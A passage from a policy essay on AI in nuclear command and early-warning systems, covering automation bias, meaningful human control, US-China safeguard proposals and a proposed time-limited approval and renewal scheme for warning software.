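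International talks have made less progress. Governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without a shared definition, it is hard to write a rule about when such a weapon needs retesting.

### Better warning or nominal control

McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI will be hugely beneficial for detection and early warning, and that the restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons. Agahi lists some possible benefits, such as software that compares the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or detects unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

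The case for using AI to find faulty equipment is stronger than the case for using it to compare heat signatures. Warning systems produce huge amounts of normal data every day, so a model would have plenty of examples of healthy equipment. It might well have detected the faulty chip that put random twos into NORAD's messages in 1980, although NORAD eventually solved that problem with an ordinary error check. Comparing heat signatures works only for missiles that someone has already observed, so it would need new data whenever an adversary fielded a new one. It might not have helped in 1983, when sunlight on clouds produced a signal that Soviet programmers had not expected.

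Sceptics worry more about how people use AI's results than about what it detects. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), retired general Shanahan argued that the greatest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, including AI in conventional systems far from the nuclear forces. He expects the newest models to worsen automation bias. Kimball's association warns that this speed may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them.

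Agahi cites the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The United States used AI to identify targets in that war and greatly shortened the time targeting took. The strike shows how much harm unchecked intelligence can do, but it alone does not show how much of the fault lay with AI, since people have also bombed the wrong buildings without using software.

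Both sides could be right about the same system. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to assess a warning from four minutes to one. A president with ten minutes in total would then have nine left to think instead of six. But if planners then shortened the procedure, or a rival moved its missiles closer, the extra three minutes would be lost and the president would depend more heavily on the model than before. The technology alone does not determine which happens, so a government that wants the extra time for deliberation has to write it into the procedure.

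I would not call human control real merely because a person presses the button. ​

The person also needs some information that has not passed through the model, and enough time to use it. Stanislav Petrov had a little of both in 1983, but the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had almost none of either, although they were formally responsible for the decision to fire.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues that states need agreements that turn the broad idea of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Two months earlier, an American and a Chinese scholar had published more specific proposals, which The Straits Times summarises in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear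 command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments do not use the term for different levels of automation.

Sisson's proposal would cover a subject that Directive 3000.09 omits. Jiang's definition could be the most useful for systems that stay in service for decades, if it required regular proof that operators can still overrule the software. As reported, though, the proposals concern who may act and how governments should talk after an incident, and they set no date for rechecking a system.

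### An approval that cannot quietly go stale

Existing documents contain most of the parts of a time-limited approval, but no public rule combines them for AI around nuclear forces. One useful source of these parts is a memorandum on defences against drones that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026), it allows temporary approvals while officials complete longer-term paperwork, and forbids repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum is meant to get equipment to troops faster, so some of its terms would need to change to suit a warning system.

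| Term | What existing documents contain | Inference for nuclear warning and planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The drone memorandum assigns someone to each approval hurdle | Name a post, not a person, and give its holder the power to suspend the system |
| Assumptions | Directive 3000.09 ties approval to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected countermeasures | Write them as numbers where possible |
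| Triggers for review | The directive requires monitoring and, for substantial modifications, new approval | Require new approval when the surroundings change, even if the software has not |
| End date | The drone memorandum allows time-limited approvals, and NSPM-11 limits some contract exceptions to a year | Make every approval lapse unless its owner renews it |
| Withdrawal | The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off | Practise working without the software |

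For the missile-track filter, the approval might assume no more than 2,000 harmless launches a year, two named types of satellite and a list of known missiles. The filter would need a review if harmless launches exceeded 2,000 a year, a third type of satellite or a new missile appeared, the model was retrained, or a third false alarm occurred within twelve months. These thresholds are invented, and the right ones would need debate, but an auditor can compare even a rough number with events.

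A missile-warning system cannot shut down on its end date as a mine can, so when approval of the filter lapses, crews should return to unfiltered tracks and separate displays. That is possible only if the old displays still work and the crews remember how to read them, so crews would need to work some shifts without the filter every few months. Those shifts would also show whether they had come to depend on the filter.

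An official would have to hold the power to switch the system off, because NSPM-11 bars companies from being able to disable AI that troops rely on. That official should preferably work outside the office that bought the software. An independent team could check the official's work during periodic fail-safe reviews.

The strongest objection to renewal is that a busy officer might sign the same form every year without checking anything. Requiring the officer to enter this year's figures beside each assumption would help, because someone would have to count the launches, for example, before entering the number.
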